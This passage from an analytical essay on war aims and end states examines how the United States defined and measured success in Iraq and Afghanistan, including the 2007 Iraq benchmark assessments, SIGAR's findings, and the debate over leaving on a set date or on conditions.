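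The banner behind President Bush read "Mission Accomplished", a stronger claim than he made in his speech. More than nine in ten American deaths in the war came after the speech.

The Joint Center for Operational Analysis (JCOA), a US military body that studies past operations, later examined how command of the war changed at this point. Early in May, CENTCOM's headquarters returned to Florida, and the Coalition Provisional Authority, which would govern Iraq for the next year, replaced the office that had arrived to manage reconstruction. These changes came just as violence began to rise. *After Saddam: Prewar Planning and the Occupation of Iraq* (Bensahel, Oliker and colleagues, 2008) also dates the official end of major combat to 1 May, but it covers another year of military operations, up to June 2004.

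Phases help a staff divide its work, but they become a hazard when headquarters mistake the end of one phase for the end of the job and prepare to leave.

### Victory in stages

By late 2005 many Americans were asking how the war would end. In November the National Security Council published the *National Strategy for Victory in Iraq*, which defined victory in three stages:

1. In the short term, Iraq makes steady progress in fighting terrorists, meeting political milestones, building institutions and raising security forces.
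2. In the medium term, Iraq leads the fight against terrorists and provides its own security, under a fully constitutional government.
3. In the longer term, Iraq is "peaceful, united, stable, and secure", has a normal place in the international community and is a partner in the war on terrorism.

The staged strategy was more useful than the pre-war list because it allowed for partial progress. Its medium-term stage comes close to what US planners call a military end state, since Iraq's security would no longer depend mainly on American soldiers. But the strategy set no threshold for moving from one stage to the next. The short-term stage describes a rate of progress, so Iraq could meet that description every year without reaching the next stage. The longer-term stage describes conditions that no commander could certify and that many countries at peace would struggle to meet.

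The administration left out a timetable on purpose. It argued that if it announced a date, insurgents would know how long they had to wait, an objection that Perry and Shalikashvili had raised about Haiti.

Iraqis then reached the main political milestones while security collapsed. They approved a constitution in October 2005, elected a parliament in December and had a permanent government by mid-2006. In February 2006 bombers destroyed the dome of the Askari mosque in Samarra, one of the holiest sites in Shia Islam, and killings between Sunni and Shia Iraqis multiplied. Iraq was acquiring the constitutional government planned for the medium-term stage without making the steady progress against terrorists that was supposed to come first.

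### Eighteen benchmarks

In January 2007 Bush announced a new strategy and began sending more than 30,000 additional military personnel, a reinforcement that became known as the "surge". It was meant to reduce the violence long enough for Iraqi politicians to make compromises. To check whether the politicians were doing their part, Congress listed 18 benchmarks for the Iraqi government in a spending law passed that May, drawn from commitments that Iraqi leaders had made since June 2006. Eight dealt with legislation and political rights, nine with security and one with reconstruction spending.

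Congress then asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for it, whether Iraq had met each benchmark. It asked the president a different question, whether Iraq was making satisfactory progress towards each one.

In July, the White House's *Initial Iraq Benchmark Assessment Report* (2007) rated progress as satisfactory on eight benchmarks, mixed on two and unsatisfactory on six, and left two unrated. In September, GAO's *Securing, Stabilizing, and Rebuilding Iraq* (2007) counted three benchmarks as met, four as partially met and eleven as not met on 30 August. Anyone who saw only the totals could think the two assessors had studied different countries. Matching the verdicts benchmark by benchmark gives another impression:

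| White House, July 2007 | GAO, 30 August 2007 | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory | Met | Committees to support the Baghdad security plan; joint security stations in Baghdad; rights of minority parties in parliament |
| Satisfactory | Partially met | Law on forming regions; three brigades for Baghdad; no safe havens for outlaws; $10 billion for reconstruction |
| Satisfactory | Not met | Review of the constitution |
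| Mixed | Not met | Election laws; less sectarian violence and no militia control of local security |
| Unsatisfactory | Not met | Reform of the ban on former Ba'ath party members; sharing of oil revenue; no political interference with commanders; even-handed policing; more units able to operate independently; no false accusations against the security forces |
| Unrated | Not met | Amnesty; disarmament of militias |

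The White House found satisfactory progress on every benchmark that GAO considered at least partially met, and on only one that GAO considered unmet. The two mostly agreed about which parts of the programme were going well, but described the results differently.

The constitution was the exception. GAO counted three steps: parliament forms a review committee, parliament votes on the committee's proposals, and the public votes on them in a referendum. Iraq needed to complete two for a rating of "partially met" but had completed only one. The White House called it satisfactory that the committee had delivered some recommendations in May and asked for an extension until the end of August. The hard issues were still open: the powers of the presidency, the powers of the regions, and the status of Kirkuk, an oil city that both Kurds and Arabs claimed.

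White House officials said they judged each benchmark by whether trends since January 2007 showed "a positive trajectory" towards satisfactory accomplishment in the near term. This test is sensible for deciding whether to change course but poor for deciding whether to stop, because a trend can stay positive for years without the benchmark being met. The officials also applied it inconsistently, giving Iraq a satisfactory rating for the law on regions even though parliament had passed it in October 2006, three months before the period they said they were measuring.

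GAO's test had the opposite fault, since a bill awaiting its final vote and a bill nobody had started drafting would both count as "not met". GAO partly corrected for this by adding a "partially met" category for 14 of the 18 benchmarks, although Congress had asked only whether Iraq had met them. Without that category, GAO would have reported 3 benchmarks met and 15 not met. It also recommended that future reports state which step in the legislative process each bill had reached, which would have given Congress more information than either set of verdicts.

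### What the benchmarks measured

Iraq fully met three benchmarks, all of which concerned whether something existed. The government had set up the committees for the Baghdad security plan, so both assessors counted that benchmark as met, although the White House added that the committees' contribution so far "has not been adequate". GAO counted the benchmark for joint security stations, neighbourhood posts that Iraqi and coalition forces shared, as met because 32 of the planned 34 were in place. Congress had called for "all" of them, and the Iraqis had needed substantial coalition help to set them up.

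The third covered the rights of minority parties. GAO judged it met because Iraq's constitution and parliamentary rules protected those rights. Its auditors added that minorities outside parliament were suffering killings, abductions and forced conversions. The State Department objected, correctly, that this went beyond the benchmark, but the benchmark was flawed because it left out such abuses. In planners' terms, these three were measures of performance, and Congress had wanted to know about effects.

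The benchmarks closest to real effects were much harder to judge, including one that required less sectarian violence. Military data showed a fall since February, which the White House accepted while warning that it might not last. GAO looked for "clear and reliable evidence" of a fall and did not find any. To count a killing as sectarian, an analyst has to know the killer's motive, which is often unknown. GAO therefore looked at attacks on civilians in general, which had stayed about level for six months. The drop in total attacks in July came mainly from fewer attacks on coalition troops. On this benchmark, the two assessors read the evidence differently and reached different verdicts because GAO required stronger proof.

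The number of army units able to operate independently fell between March and July, and both assessors marked Iraq down for it. According to the White House, one reason was that the authorised size of units had gone up by 20 per cent, so a unit with the same equipment as before could drop below the standard. Shortages of officers and combat losses also contributed, so the decline was partly real, but the total alone didn't show how much of it was.

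The White House and GAO also used different measures of progress on reconstruction funding. Iraq had allocated $10 billion for reconstruction, and the White House judged progress satisfactory because the finance ministry was passing money on to other ministries. GAO's auditors pointed out that ministries had not necessarily spent the money they received, and found that central ministries had spent about 24 per cent of their share by mid-July. A further measure would have been whether Iraqis had reliable electricity.

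The benchmarks for amnesty and militia disarmament had a different defect. The White House declined to rate them because the preconditions were missing. No major armed group was willing to stop fighting, so there was nobody suitable to pardon or disarm. Disarmament first required security and political reconciliation, which the benchmarks were supposed to help bring about. Iraq could have met these two benchmarks early only by passing laws that even American officials thought premature.

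### Benchmarks without consequences

Congress had written that American strategy "shall be conditioned on" Iraq meeting the benchmarks. For any unsatisfactory verdict, the president had to describe how he would revise the strategy, but the White House repeatedly wrote that no revision was necessary. Congress had also made about $1.5 billion in economic aid depend on progress, but the law let the president waive that condition, and he did (Congressional Research Service, 2008).

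No one specified how many benchmarks Iraq would have to meet before the troops could leave. The White House's end state in 2007 was a democratic Iraq that could govern, defend and sustain itself and would help the United States against terrorists. The White House called this a long-term goal that would depend especially on diplomatic, economic and political power. That suggests the military's end state fell somewhere short of this goal, but the benchmarks did not define it. A president could continue a policy even if the benchmarks showed it was failing. The opposite rule would have been strange too, because withdrawing the troops when Iraq's parliament missed a deadline could have wrecked the security that legislators needed in order to negotiate.

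The president's second assessment came ten days after GAO's. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on the Iraq Benchmark Assessment Report* (2007) rated nine benchmarks satisfactory and seven unsatisfactory, with two still unrated. Reform of the ban on former Ba'athists was newly rated satisfactory. Parliament had not passed the law, but political leaders had signed an accord in late August that covered a draft.

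The White House statement also argued that Iraq was achieving the "effects" the benchmarks were supposed to produce, even though it had not met the benchmarks themselves. Baghdad was already sharing oil revenue with the provinces, and many former insurgents were receiving immunity and joining the security forces. Doctrine supports judging progress by effects, because a law is only a means. But without a law the government could stop sharing revenue whenever it liked, and the Sunni provinces wanted one because they didn't trust the government to continue. The timing also invites suspicion, because officials began to prefer effects to formal benchmarks when Iraq was failing to meet them.

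A year later the administration preferred the benchmarks again. By October 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service, it was citing the achievement of almost all the major legislative ones. By then, Iraq's parliament had passed laws on former Ba'athists, amnesty and provincial elections, but it still had not passed the oil law when the Americans left.

### Leaving on a date

In November 2008 the US and Iraqi governments signed an agreement requiring US combat forces to leave Iraq's cities by 30 June 2009 and all US forces to leave the country by 31 December 2011. The withdrawal did not depend on any conditions, such as Iraq sharing its oil revenue, disarming its militias or training more battalions.

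Bush had opposed a timetable for years, but the Iraqi side pressed him into accepting one. Iraqi voters wanted the foreign soldiers gone, and the prime minister, Nuri al-Maliki, faced elections. Iraq's parliament approved the agreement, but Congress never voted on it. The outcome resembles one of NATO's four kinds of termination, in which the host nation ends the operation. Unlike Clinton's dates for Bosnia, this deadline could not be changed without Iraq's agreement.

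When Barack Obama took office in January 2009, the date for the final withdrawal was already set. The next month he set out a shorter goal, an Iraq that was "sovereign, stable, and self-reliant", and said American troops could not stay until Iraq was perfect. This end state could still guide what the troops did in the time they had left, but no longer when they went home. In 2011 the two governments discussed keeping a small force to train Iraqi soldiers. The talks failed, mainly over whether Iraqi courts could try Americans, and the last troops drove into Kuwait that December. Obama told soldiers at Fort Bragg that they were leaving behind a sovereign, stable and self-reliant country, repeating the words of his 2009 goal.

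In June 2014 the Islamic State, a jihadist group that had grown strong in the Syrian civil war, captured Mosul from a much larger Iraqi force, which fled. American advisers arrived that month, and American aircraft began bombing in August. Hooker and Collins, the editors of *Lessons Encountered*, a National Defense University study of the Iraq and Afghanistan wars, describe the Iraq campaign in their *Introduction* (2015) as one that the United States formally closed in 2011 and then reopened.

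The return is strong evidence that Iraq could not defend itself in 2014. It is weaker evidence about 2011, because much had changed by 2014, including the war in neighboring Syria. Iraq had arguably reached the end state and then lost it, but two and a half years is short by the standard of NATO planners, who want an end state that lasts without foreign troops.

The weaknesses were already known in 2007, when both assessors found political interference in the army's command, sectarian policing and too few units that could operate independently. In the years before Mosul fell, Maliki put loyal officers in important commands, and many Sunnis regarded the army as an occupying force. The unmet benchmarks had covered the right problems, but the agreement let the Americans leave without anyone deciding whether Iraq had solved them.

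### Was the end state the problem?

On one reading, the United States never properly decided what it wanted in Iraq. "Democratic", "stable" and "self-reliant" are matters of degree, and nobody set a minimum. Most of them also describe the behaviour of Iraqi politicians, whom American generals did not command. Hooker and Collins give this view some support. They want civilian and military planners to start from the desired political end state and work back to the present, and they tell officers to press for clarity when an objective is poorly defined. They also want agencies to develop measures of progress early and use them consistently. In Iraq, the administration moved from a curve of troop numbers to three stages, then to 18 benchmarks, and then to the benchmarks' "effects", all in five years, so nobody could follow a single measure from the invasion to the withdrawal.

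But Hooker and Collins also explain why officers who ask for a clear end state will often be disappointed. Civilian policymakers usually lack a background in military planning and form policy goals through discussion and consensus. They may have no more precise goal to give the staff because they are still debating it, and the debate changes as the war does.

One reason for leaving the political end state partly open was specific to Iraq. The United States wanted Iraqis to govern themselves, so it couldn't consistently decide in advance how they would share power between Baghdad and the regions or what they would do about Kirkuk. Fully specifying the political end state would have meant writing Iraq's constitution for them. Some of the vagueness that critics complain about left Iraqis the room they needed to make their own decisions.

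For Hooker and Collins, the worst failing in Iraq was having too few troops early on to establish order and begin stability operations. They judge that this hastened an insurgency that grew into a sectarian civil war. Pre-war intelligence also misjudged the state of Iraq's police and infrastructure, so the planners counted on institutions that couldn't do the work. On this account, a plan with a better-worded end state would still have relied on the same wrong assumptions.

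The reply is mostly persuasive, but it treats two connected failures as separate. Troop numbers were low partly because planners had not worked out what forces the political goals would need, even though CENTCOM had copied those goals into its own guidance. Even a vague end state could have helped. If the staff had treated the rule of law as something the plan had to produce, they would have had to ask who would police Baghdad in the meantime, and their optimism about the Iraqi police would at least have been written down where someone could challenge it.

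The surge comes closest to testing how much additional resources could achieve. Violence fell sharply after the extra troops arrived, and the administration credited them with the decline. Other developments also helped. Tribes in Anbar province had been turning against al-Qaeda before most of the reinforcements arrived, and Muqtada al-Sadr, who led the largest Shia militia, ordered a ceasefire in August 2007. Even if the troops deserve most of the credit, the conditions that improved most were those that soldiers can affect. Politicians passed several of the promised laws once it was safer to negotiate, as the strategy's planners had expected. They did not resolve the status of Kirkuk or agree on the oil law, and more troops were unlikely to change that.

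## Afghanistan, 2001 to 2021

American forces went into Afghanistan in 2001 to destroy al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks of 11 September, and to stop it from using the country as a base again. Four presidents kept that purpose, but they disagreed about what Afghanistan had to look like before the troops could go home. The last troops left in August 2021, two weeks after the government they had supported fell to the Taliban, which they had driven from power in 2001.

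### Five versions of the aim

The Afghanistan War Commission's *Second Interim Report* (2025) divides the war into periods and describes what the United States wanted in each. Congress created the commission in 2021 to study decisions made throughout the war. The aims in the table follow the report. The tests in the last two columns are inferences from the wording of each aim, since the report includes none.

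| Year | Aim | What would have counted as finished | Who could have confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Destroy al-Qaeda in Afghanistan and remove the Taliban government that sheltered it | The Taliban out of power; al-Qaeda's leaders dead or in custody | Anyone in Kabul, for the Taliban; intelligence agencies, for al-Qaeda |
| 2009 | Step up counterterrorism, stabilise the Afghan government, reverse the Taliban's momentum and weaken them enough to open other options, such as a settlement | A government that kept working as foreign troops left; a Taliban ready to negotiate | Commanders, for the momentum; only the Taliban's leaders, for their readiness |
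| 2014 | Hand security to Afghan forces while still advising them and striking terrorists | Afghan forces holding the country without American help | Nobody, as long as the Americans were helping |
| 2017 | Check the Taliban's resurgence, strengthen the Afghan government and avoid a hasty exit | "Conditions on the ground", with no threshold | The president |
| 2020 | Withdraw all troops on a timetable in return for Taliban promises about terrorism | The last soldier gone; no terrorist threat to the United States from Afghan soil | Anyone, for the withdrawal; intelligence agencies, in part, for the promises |

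American aircraft and special forces, working with Afghan militias, had toppled the Taliban by December 2001, finishing half of their task in about two months. They could not finish the other half, because Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, escaped from the mountains at Tora Bora and his group found a new sanctuary in Pakistan. Nobody had settled how the war should end, and the president and CENTCOM were already turning to Iraq.

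In 2009 President Barack Obama set new aims for the war and sent tens of thousands of extra troops. One aim was to reverse the Taliban's momentum. Because that is a change of direction, a commander could report it every year, like the "steady progress" in the Iraq strategy of 2005. In May 2011 American commandos killed bin Laden in Pakistan. Under the aims of 2001, that would have been an obvious time to ask whether the job was done. The Afghanistan War Commission says the raid achieved a central part of the war's original objective but did not shorten the war.

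The combat mission officially ended in December 2014, although air strikes and special operations continued. The commission is still asking whether this period was a transition towards stability or a slow retreat.

In August 2017 President Donald Trump promised a clear definition of victory, then listed attacking enemies, obliterating the Islamic State, crushing al-Qaeda, preventing a Taliban takeover and stopping mass attacks on America. A force could in theory finish obliterating or crushing something, but the other three tasks could continue indefinitely. The agreement his negotiators signed with the Taliban in Doha in February 2020 was far easier to check, but its main condition concerned where American soldiers were, and it left the question of who would govern Afghanistan to later talks among Afghans.

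### How keeping al-Qaeda out came to need a state

A force can finish driving a group out of a country, but someone has to keep the group out indefinitely after the force leaves. In late 2001 Washington treated the Taliban and al-Qaeda as a single enemy, so it would not consider leaving that job to the Taliban. The Taliban took no part in the Bonn conference that set up Afghanistan's new political order, and over the next few years the United States rejected their attempts to reconcile, which left the job to a new Afghan state.

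The reasoning that followed appears in SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025), the last publication of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, an independent office that audited the rebuilding effort. It had four steps:

1. The United States helps the Afghan government restore security, improve the rule of law, revive the economy and provide roads, electricity, schools and health care.
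2. Afghans come to see their government as capable and legitimate.
3. Support for the Taliban falls, and they eventually lose.
4. Al-Qaeda becomes less likely to return.

Al-Qaeda appears only in the last step. American soldiers could do part of the first step, but the second depended on what millions of Afghans thought of their own officials, and nobody defined how much legitimacy would be enough. The third required defeating an insurgency that could rest and resupply in Pakistan. The results then had to last after the troops left.

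The aim grew quickly. In April 2002 President George W. Bush called for a Marshall Plan for Afghanistan, a reference to the American programme that helped rebuild western Europe in the 1940s. That December, Congress passed a law calling for an Afghan government that was "broad-based, multi-ethnic, gender-sensitive, and fully representative". At the time, nearly two-thirds of Afghan adults could not read or write, and a quarter of children died before the age of five. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) objects to the word "reconstruction" because much of the work involved creating institutions that Afghanistan had never had.

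The way the United States delivered its help also prolonged the task, because a ministry does not learn to run schools while a contractor is running them. According to the Afghanistan War Commission, American policy made Afghan self-reliance a critical condition for ending the war, but contractors, American agencies and military units often delivered services without going through Afghan authorities.

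It isn't clear that keeping al-Qaeda out of Afghanistan ever required building up the Afghan state. After the withdrawal, the Biden administration argued that it could protect the United States from "over the horizon", with intelligence and strikes from outside the country. The commission asks why, if remote means were enough, the United States and its allies had invested so much in the Afghan state. In July 2022 an American drone killed bin Laden's successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, at a house in Kabul. Supporters of remote operations could cite the strike as evidence that they work, while critics could object that al-Qaeda's leader had been living in the capital. It is also a little unfair to judge the planners of 2001 against this option, since they had only just begun to use armed drones.

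### What the official inquiries have found

The Afghanistan War Commission lists twelve themes from its research and warns that they are not final judgments. It calls the first "One Purpose, Multiple Objectives, and Myriad Ways". The purpose was to prevent further attacks on the American homeland. Agencies pursued it through counterterrorism, state-building and the development of Afghan security forces, and the last two efforts ended when the Afghan government collapsed. Counterterrorism had more success. Al-Qaeda was damaged, bin Laden was killed, and there was no second attack on the scale of 2001. The commission is examining whether the measures of success for counterterrorism fitted the goal of building a state. They may not have, because a raid that kills a wanted man and his neighbours can count as a counterterrorism success and also turn a village against the government.

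The commission also describes "strategic drift", in which a narrow mission against al-Qaeda became an effort to build a viable state, and successive administrations then repeatedly expanded and cut back their ambitions and resources. It has not decided what caused the resulting strains. The possible causes it names are overly ambitious or incompatible aims, resources that did not match those aims, and different timetables for military action and political development.

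The Afghanistan War Commission (2026) followed a year later with a progress report that contains no findings. By the end of July 2026 the commission had held 381 formal interviews with 307 people and begun drafting. In May and August the White House gave it documents on the Obama surge, the negotiations with the Taliban and the Biden administration's deliberations during the withdrawal. The commissioners therefore wrote their twelve themes before seeing some of the most relevant records, which is a good reason to treat the themes as provisional. The final report was due in August 2026, but a week after the progress report Chaudhary and Jackson (2026) announced an extension to August 2027 in *A Statement From The Co-Chairs Of The Afghanistan War Commission*.

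SIGAR published its final report in December 2025, shortly before closing. Congress appropriated $148.2 billion for reconstruction between 2002 and June 2025, all but about $3.5 billion of it before the withdrawal. Even allowing for inflation, that is more than the United States spent on the Marshall Plan. About 60 per cent of the reconstruction money went to security, most of it to the Afghan army and police. Fighting the war cost another $763 billion.

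SIGAR's auditors identified between $26.0 billion and $29.2 billion in waste, fraud and abuse. They could count only what they examined, so the true figure is probably higher. But the upper estimate is still only a fifth of the total, and the auditors' main criticisms concern what the money was for. They found that the government:

- struggled throughout to form a coherent strategy
- set timelines that rewarded fast spending
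- built institutions and infrastructure that Afghans could not sustain
- rarely monitored its programmes well enough to know what effect they had

They call the outcome of nation-building a complete failure and say the United States may never have been able to meet the goals it had set.

That verdict covers reconstruction, the office's mandate, and leaves open how far the war achieved its counterterrorism aim. It also draws on interviews with former officials after the collapse, when it was easy to be pessimistic. John Sopko, who led the office for more than a decade, told Straight Arrow News' *US spent $145 billion rebuilding Afghanistan. Nearly $30 billion was wasted* that the report was a good summary, but that he would have focused less on listing audits and more on the big issues. In an earlier lessons report from 2021, quoted in ProPublica's *What the US Didn't Learn in Afghanistan*,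 the office still stated the goal conditionally after twenty years, writing that if it was to leave behind a country that could sustain itself and pose little threat, the picture was "bleak".

### Counting soldiers and districts

Officials could not observe whether Afghanistan would stand on its own, so they relied on things they could count, most prominently the size of the Afghan army and police. When President Joe Biden announced the final withdrawal in April 2021, he cited a standing force of more than 300,000. He used the figure again in July, comparing it with roughly 75,000 Taliban. The Pentagon's press secretary repeated the 300,000 figure on 9 August, six days before the government fell.

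Some of those soldiers and police did not exist. Corrupt officers kept "ghosts" on the payroll and took their salaries, a problem SIGAR had raised before. On 24 June 2021 the payroll system listed 111,850 police, with 96.5 per cent present for duty. On 14 August, when the Taliban had taken most of the country, it listed 112,924, with 93.5 per cent present. Khalid Payenda, a former acting finance minister, later said that the army and police together had perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 real members at best. That is one man's estimate after the fact, but the payroll data are hardly reliable enough to disprove it.

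Afghan units' dependence on American support was a larger problem than inaccurate headcounts, and even an accurate count would have missed it. The United States had modeled the Afghan forces closely on its own, with equipment and systems that needed highly trained people to run them. A headcount can show that a soldier is armed and at his post, but not whether he will have ammunition or air support next month, or whether he will fight without them. In planners' terms, force size was a measure of performance, because it recorded how many people the United States was helping to train and pay.

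District control was a better indicator because it measured conditions in the country. For several years the American-led command rated each district as controlled or influenced by the government, controlled or influenced by the insurgents, or contested. The government's share fell from about 72 per cent in late 2015 to about 54 per cent in late 2018. According to Defense One (2025), Gene Aloise, the acting inspector general, told reporters that his office's quarterly reports had tracked the growing number of districts falling to the Taliban, and that "you could predict the future" from them.

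He was right about the direction, but the ratings were less useful for predicting speed. A rating of "government control" showed that the government held a district that month, but not whether the local police would defend it. By July 2021 the Taliban held half the districts, many of which they had taken without resistance. The first provincial capital fell on 6 August and Kabul on 15 August.

The command classified much of the data on Afghan casualties, attrition and readiness in 2017. It stopped rating districts in 2019, saying the ratings were of limited use for its commander's decisions, and restricted the figures on enemy attacks after the Doha agreement. There were reasons for each step. The ratings involved a lot of judgement, and the casualty data could have shown the Taliban which Afghan units were losing men fastest. But the public lost these measures during years when the war was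 mostly going badly, while officials could still cite the total size of the Afghan force in speeches.

Spending also became an indicator. In 2009 the Department of Defense began to describe money as a "weapons system", and superiors often judged commanders by how much they had spent from a fund for quick local projects. Average annual income rose from $117 in 2001 to $669 in 2012, but SIGAR attributes the gains to lavish foreign spending. In 2020 the Afghan government still received almost four times as much in grants as it raised in revenue.

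American money could raise force size, project spending and average income, so increases in them were poor evidence of whether Afghanistan could manage without the United States. Iraq's benchmarks had a similar problem, since a law could be passed or a committee formed without producing the result Congress wanted. Elections were a closer test of the government's legitimacy. Only about a tenth of eligible voters turned out for the 2019 presidential election, and the two leading candidates then held rival inaugurations.

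### Was the end state attainable?

Many of the officials SIGAR interviewed now think the United States was attempting something impossible, though they disagree about when it became impossible. William Wood, the ambassador from 2007 to 2009, felt even in his early days that "we were kidding ourselves". Carter Malkasian, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, believed that by 2012 very few people expected to defeat the insurgency and leave the government fully in control.

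Tuck (2016), who teaches at Britain's staff college, makes a broader version of this argument in *The "Practice" Problem*. He criticises the doctrine for stabilisation, the work of restoring order and government in a country damaged by war. The officers who write this doctrine assume that rebuilding a state is a matter of preparation and technique, but he points out that scholars disagree about whether outsiders can do it at all.

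The sceptics in Tuck's survey base their case on past military occupations. David Edelstein studied 24 since 1815 and found seven major successes, six of them around the end of the Second World War. He attributed the successes mainly to circumstances, such as an outside threat that occupier and occupied both feared, and gave little credit to the occupiers' doctrine.

The sceptics also argue that the principles of state-building conflict. Building institutions takes a long time, but the longer foreign soldiers stay, the more people resent them. A weak state needs a lot of money, but aid on that scale gives its leaders less reason to collect taxes and more opportunities to steal.

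Other scholars think outsiders can succeed if they change their approach, but they disagree about how. Some would build courts, police and ministries before holding elections, although a government without elections may soon lose its legitimacy. Others would begin with local communities, although war often destroys the local groups they would need. Still others would combine foreign models with local customs. Tuck replies that the United States and its allies largely tried this in Afghanistan, where warlords used a traditional assembly, the Loya Jirga, to make their power official.

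He concludes that doctrine has no agreed "theory of victory", meaning an account of how outside intervention produces a working liberal state. Without one, he suggests, better techniques may only delay defeat.

This is a serious problem for anyone who plans backwards from an end state. To work back from "Afghans regard their government as legitimate", a staff has to know what makes people regard a government as legitimate. If nobody knows, the staff can fill the plan with whatever the force already does, such as digging wells or training police, and it will still look complete. The United States had a theory in Afghanistan, the four steps that SIGAR describes, but its agencies seldom checked whether the first step was producing the second.

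Tuck's argument is weaker as proof that the task was impossible, because people manage to do many things that experts disagree about. He also reports the case for intervention fairly. Roland Paris, one of its defenders, argues that countries which received such missions are probably better off than they would have been otherwise, and most are no longer at war. In Bosnia, for example, the killing stopped. But Paris is defending a smaller end state than the one Congress wrote into law in 2002.

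A smaller end state for Afghanistan might have been a political settlement that included the Taliban and kept al-Qaeda out. Nobody knows whether it would have worked, because the United States refused to try it when the Taliban were weakest. Douglas Lute, a former deputy national security adviser, told SIGAR that leaving them out of the Bonn conference "set the fuse" for the fall of Kabul. Ronald Neumann, a former ambassador, thinks it unfair to call this a mistake. The Taliban had more or less dissolved in 2002, and he asks how much foresight it would have taken to include a beaten army. His defence is reasonable for 2002 but weaker for each later year in which the insurgency grew.

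### Changing aims and unsuitable means

A second explanation is that the United States could have reached its end state but kept changing it. The commission's theme of strategic drift supports this explanation. However, SIGAR's auditors write that a stable, democratic and accountable Afghan government remained a central goal for twenty years. Both accounts can be true if the written goal stayed much the same while presidents changed their views on how much effort it deserved, how long it should take and how much of it would be enough.

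The war in Iraq caused the largest of these changes in effort. Lute recalled that drones, special forces teams and combat brigades always went to Iraq first. James Dobbins, a former special representative for the region, described several years of "calculated neglect". But Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group, doubts that more American attention would have helped, because the forces already in the country were making things worse. Jacqueline Hazelton, formerly of the Naval War College, agrees that more resources would only have made the problem worse.

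Their objection is strong. Changing aims wasted money and confused allies, but blaming the defeat on those changes assumes that some version of the strategy would have worked if the United States had stuck to it, and the commission has not yet identified one.

The third explanation, which has the most concrete evidence, is that the goal was clear enough but the means did not fit it. To hunt the Taliban and al-Qaeda, American forces relied on strongmen whom many Afghans feared. Nick Carter, a British general who served several tours in the country, said that the governor of Kandahar, Gul Agha Sherzai, had passed off people he wanted to get rid of as Taliban. Coalition forces believed him and attacked those people, which pushed others into the insurgency. Abdul Raziq, a police commander in the same province, received American money, equipment and training although he was widely accused of torture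 and murder. An American general credited him with "absolute security", because he killed anyone who crossed him.

American officials knew how Raziq operated when they chose him. He delivered the security sought in the first step of the plan, but his methods damaged the legitimacy sought in the second. Without such men, the Americans would have needed another way to hold Kandahar, probably with more foreign soldiers, whose presence also caused resentment. The mismatch of means therefore stemmed partly from the problem described in the first explanation, that the parts of the end state were hard to achieve together.

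The Afghan army is a better example of an avoidable mistake. The United States could have built a simpler force that Afghans could supply and maintain, without giving up any of its political aims. Such a force might still have lost, but it would have shown sooner how much fighting the Afghan government could sustain alone.

The evidence best supports a limited version of the first explanation. The democratic, self-sustaining state in the American plans was probably unachievable with any commitment the United States would make, and poor means made it even harder to achieve. John Tierney, a former congressman, told SIGAR that success would have taken something like a million troops and the colonisation of the country. His number is rhetorical, but no president proposed anything close to it. The changing aims better explain why the war lasted so long, because each new strategy gave officials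 a reason to wait for results before deciding whether the goal was possible.

### Leaving on a date or on conditions

Obama announced the surge in December 2009 and said the extra troops would start to leave after 18 months. He meant the deadline to limit the commitment and press Kabul to take over the fighting. It had the weakness that Perry and Shalikashvili had described over Haiti, because opponents also knew the date. At a hearing in June 2025, members of the Afghanistan War Commission explored how the timetable had sent mixed signals to different audiences and may have made the surge harder to carry out.

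Withdrawals began in July 2011, and NATO planned to hand over responsibility for security by the end of 2014. In May 2014 Obama said that all but a small force at the embassy would be gone by the end of 2016. In October 2015, with the Taliban gaining ground, he dropped that plan. Troop numbers fell throughout these years while American officials professed a long-term commitment. According to the commission's interviews, Afghans, Pakistanis and the Taliban were trying to work out which signal to believe.

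In 2017 Trump replaced withdrawal dates with conditions, saying that "conditions on the ground—not arbitrary timetables" would guide the strategy. This was attractive because the Taliban could no longer simply wait for a known date. But the approach could end the mission only if someone specified the conditions and the level that would be enough. Conditions also bring back the problem Lake had seen in open-ended peacekeeping, since leaders who depend on foreign troops have less reason to learn to do without them.

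By 2018 Trump appeared to have lost confidence in the strategy. His officials negotiated with the Taliban without the Afghan government. The Doha agreement of 2020 both set a fourteen-month timetable for withdrawal and tied the withdrawal to the Taliban's promises on terrorism. It did not require the Taliban and the Afghan government to reach a settlement before the Americans left. American troop numbers kept falling while violence inside Afghanistan increased.

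Biden inherited the withdrawal date, postponed it by a few months and removed the remaining conditions. He argued in April 2021 that the United States could not keep extending its stay in the hope of creating ideal circumstances for leaving. This was hard to answer, because officials had repeatedly promised for ten years that Afghan forces would soon be ready. But his confidence that those forces would fight on was based partly on the figure of 300,000 personnel.

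The earlier changes of plan may also have made the final date less useful, because a deadline can push a partner to prepare only if the partner believes it in time to act. Afghan leaders had seen an American president abandon a withdrawal plan before. When SIGAR studied why the Afghan government collapsed, the first factor it listed was that these leaders did not believe the Americans would leave, so they failed to prepare. When the departure proved real, it destroyed the morale of Afghan soldiers and police.

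Former officials still disagree about whether the troops should have stayed. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, wanted a slow drawdown over a "generational timeline". Hugo Llorens, who had led the embassy in Kabul, thought the military presence was affordable and more time might have brought the Taliban to a settlement. Malkasian sees very little evidence that Afghan forces would have succeeded if the United States had not announced its withdrawal, and he doubts the Taliban would ever have accepted a lasting occupation. Michael Cohen of Tufts University thinks the speed of the collapse proves that a longer stay would have made no difference.

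The speed of the collapse fits both positions. It shows that the government could not survive without American support, which is why Mattis and Llorens wanted to continue that support and why Cohen considered it pointless. Keeping troops in Afghanistan longer might well have prolonged the republic, but the advocates of staying have not shown how the extra years would have made it possible for the troops to leave.

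Andrew Natsios, who ran the American aid agency in the early years of the war, avoids this difficulty by giving up the idea of leaving. He compares Afghanistan to Japan and South Korea, where American troops have stayed for generations, and thinks a small force could have remained indefinitely. That policy is coherent, but it turns the end state into a permanent task, and the burden depends on what the troops have to do. Troops in South Korea deter an attack from across a border, while those in Afghanistan would have been supporting one side in a civil war. Michael McKinley, a former ambassador, objects to calling that war low-casualty when so many Afghans died in it.

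## Counterterrorism and the case for planning without an end state

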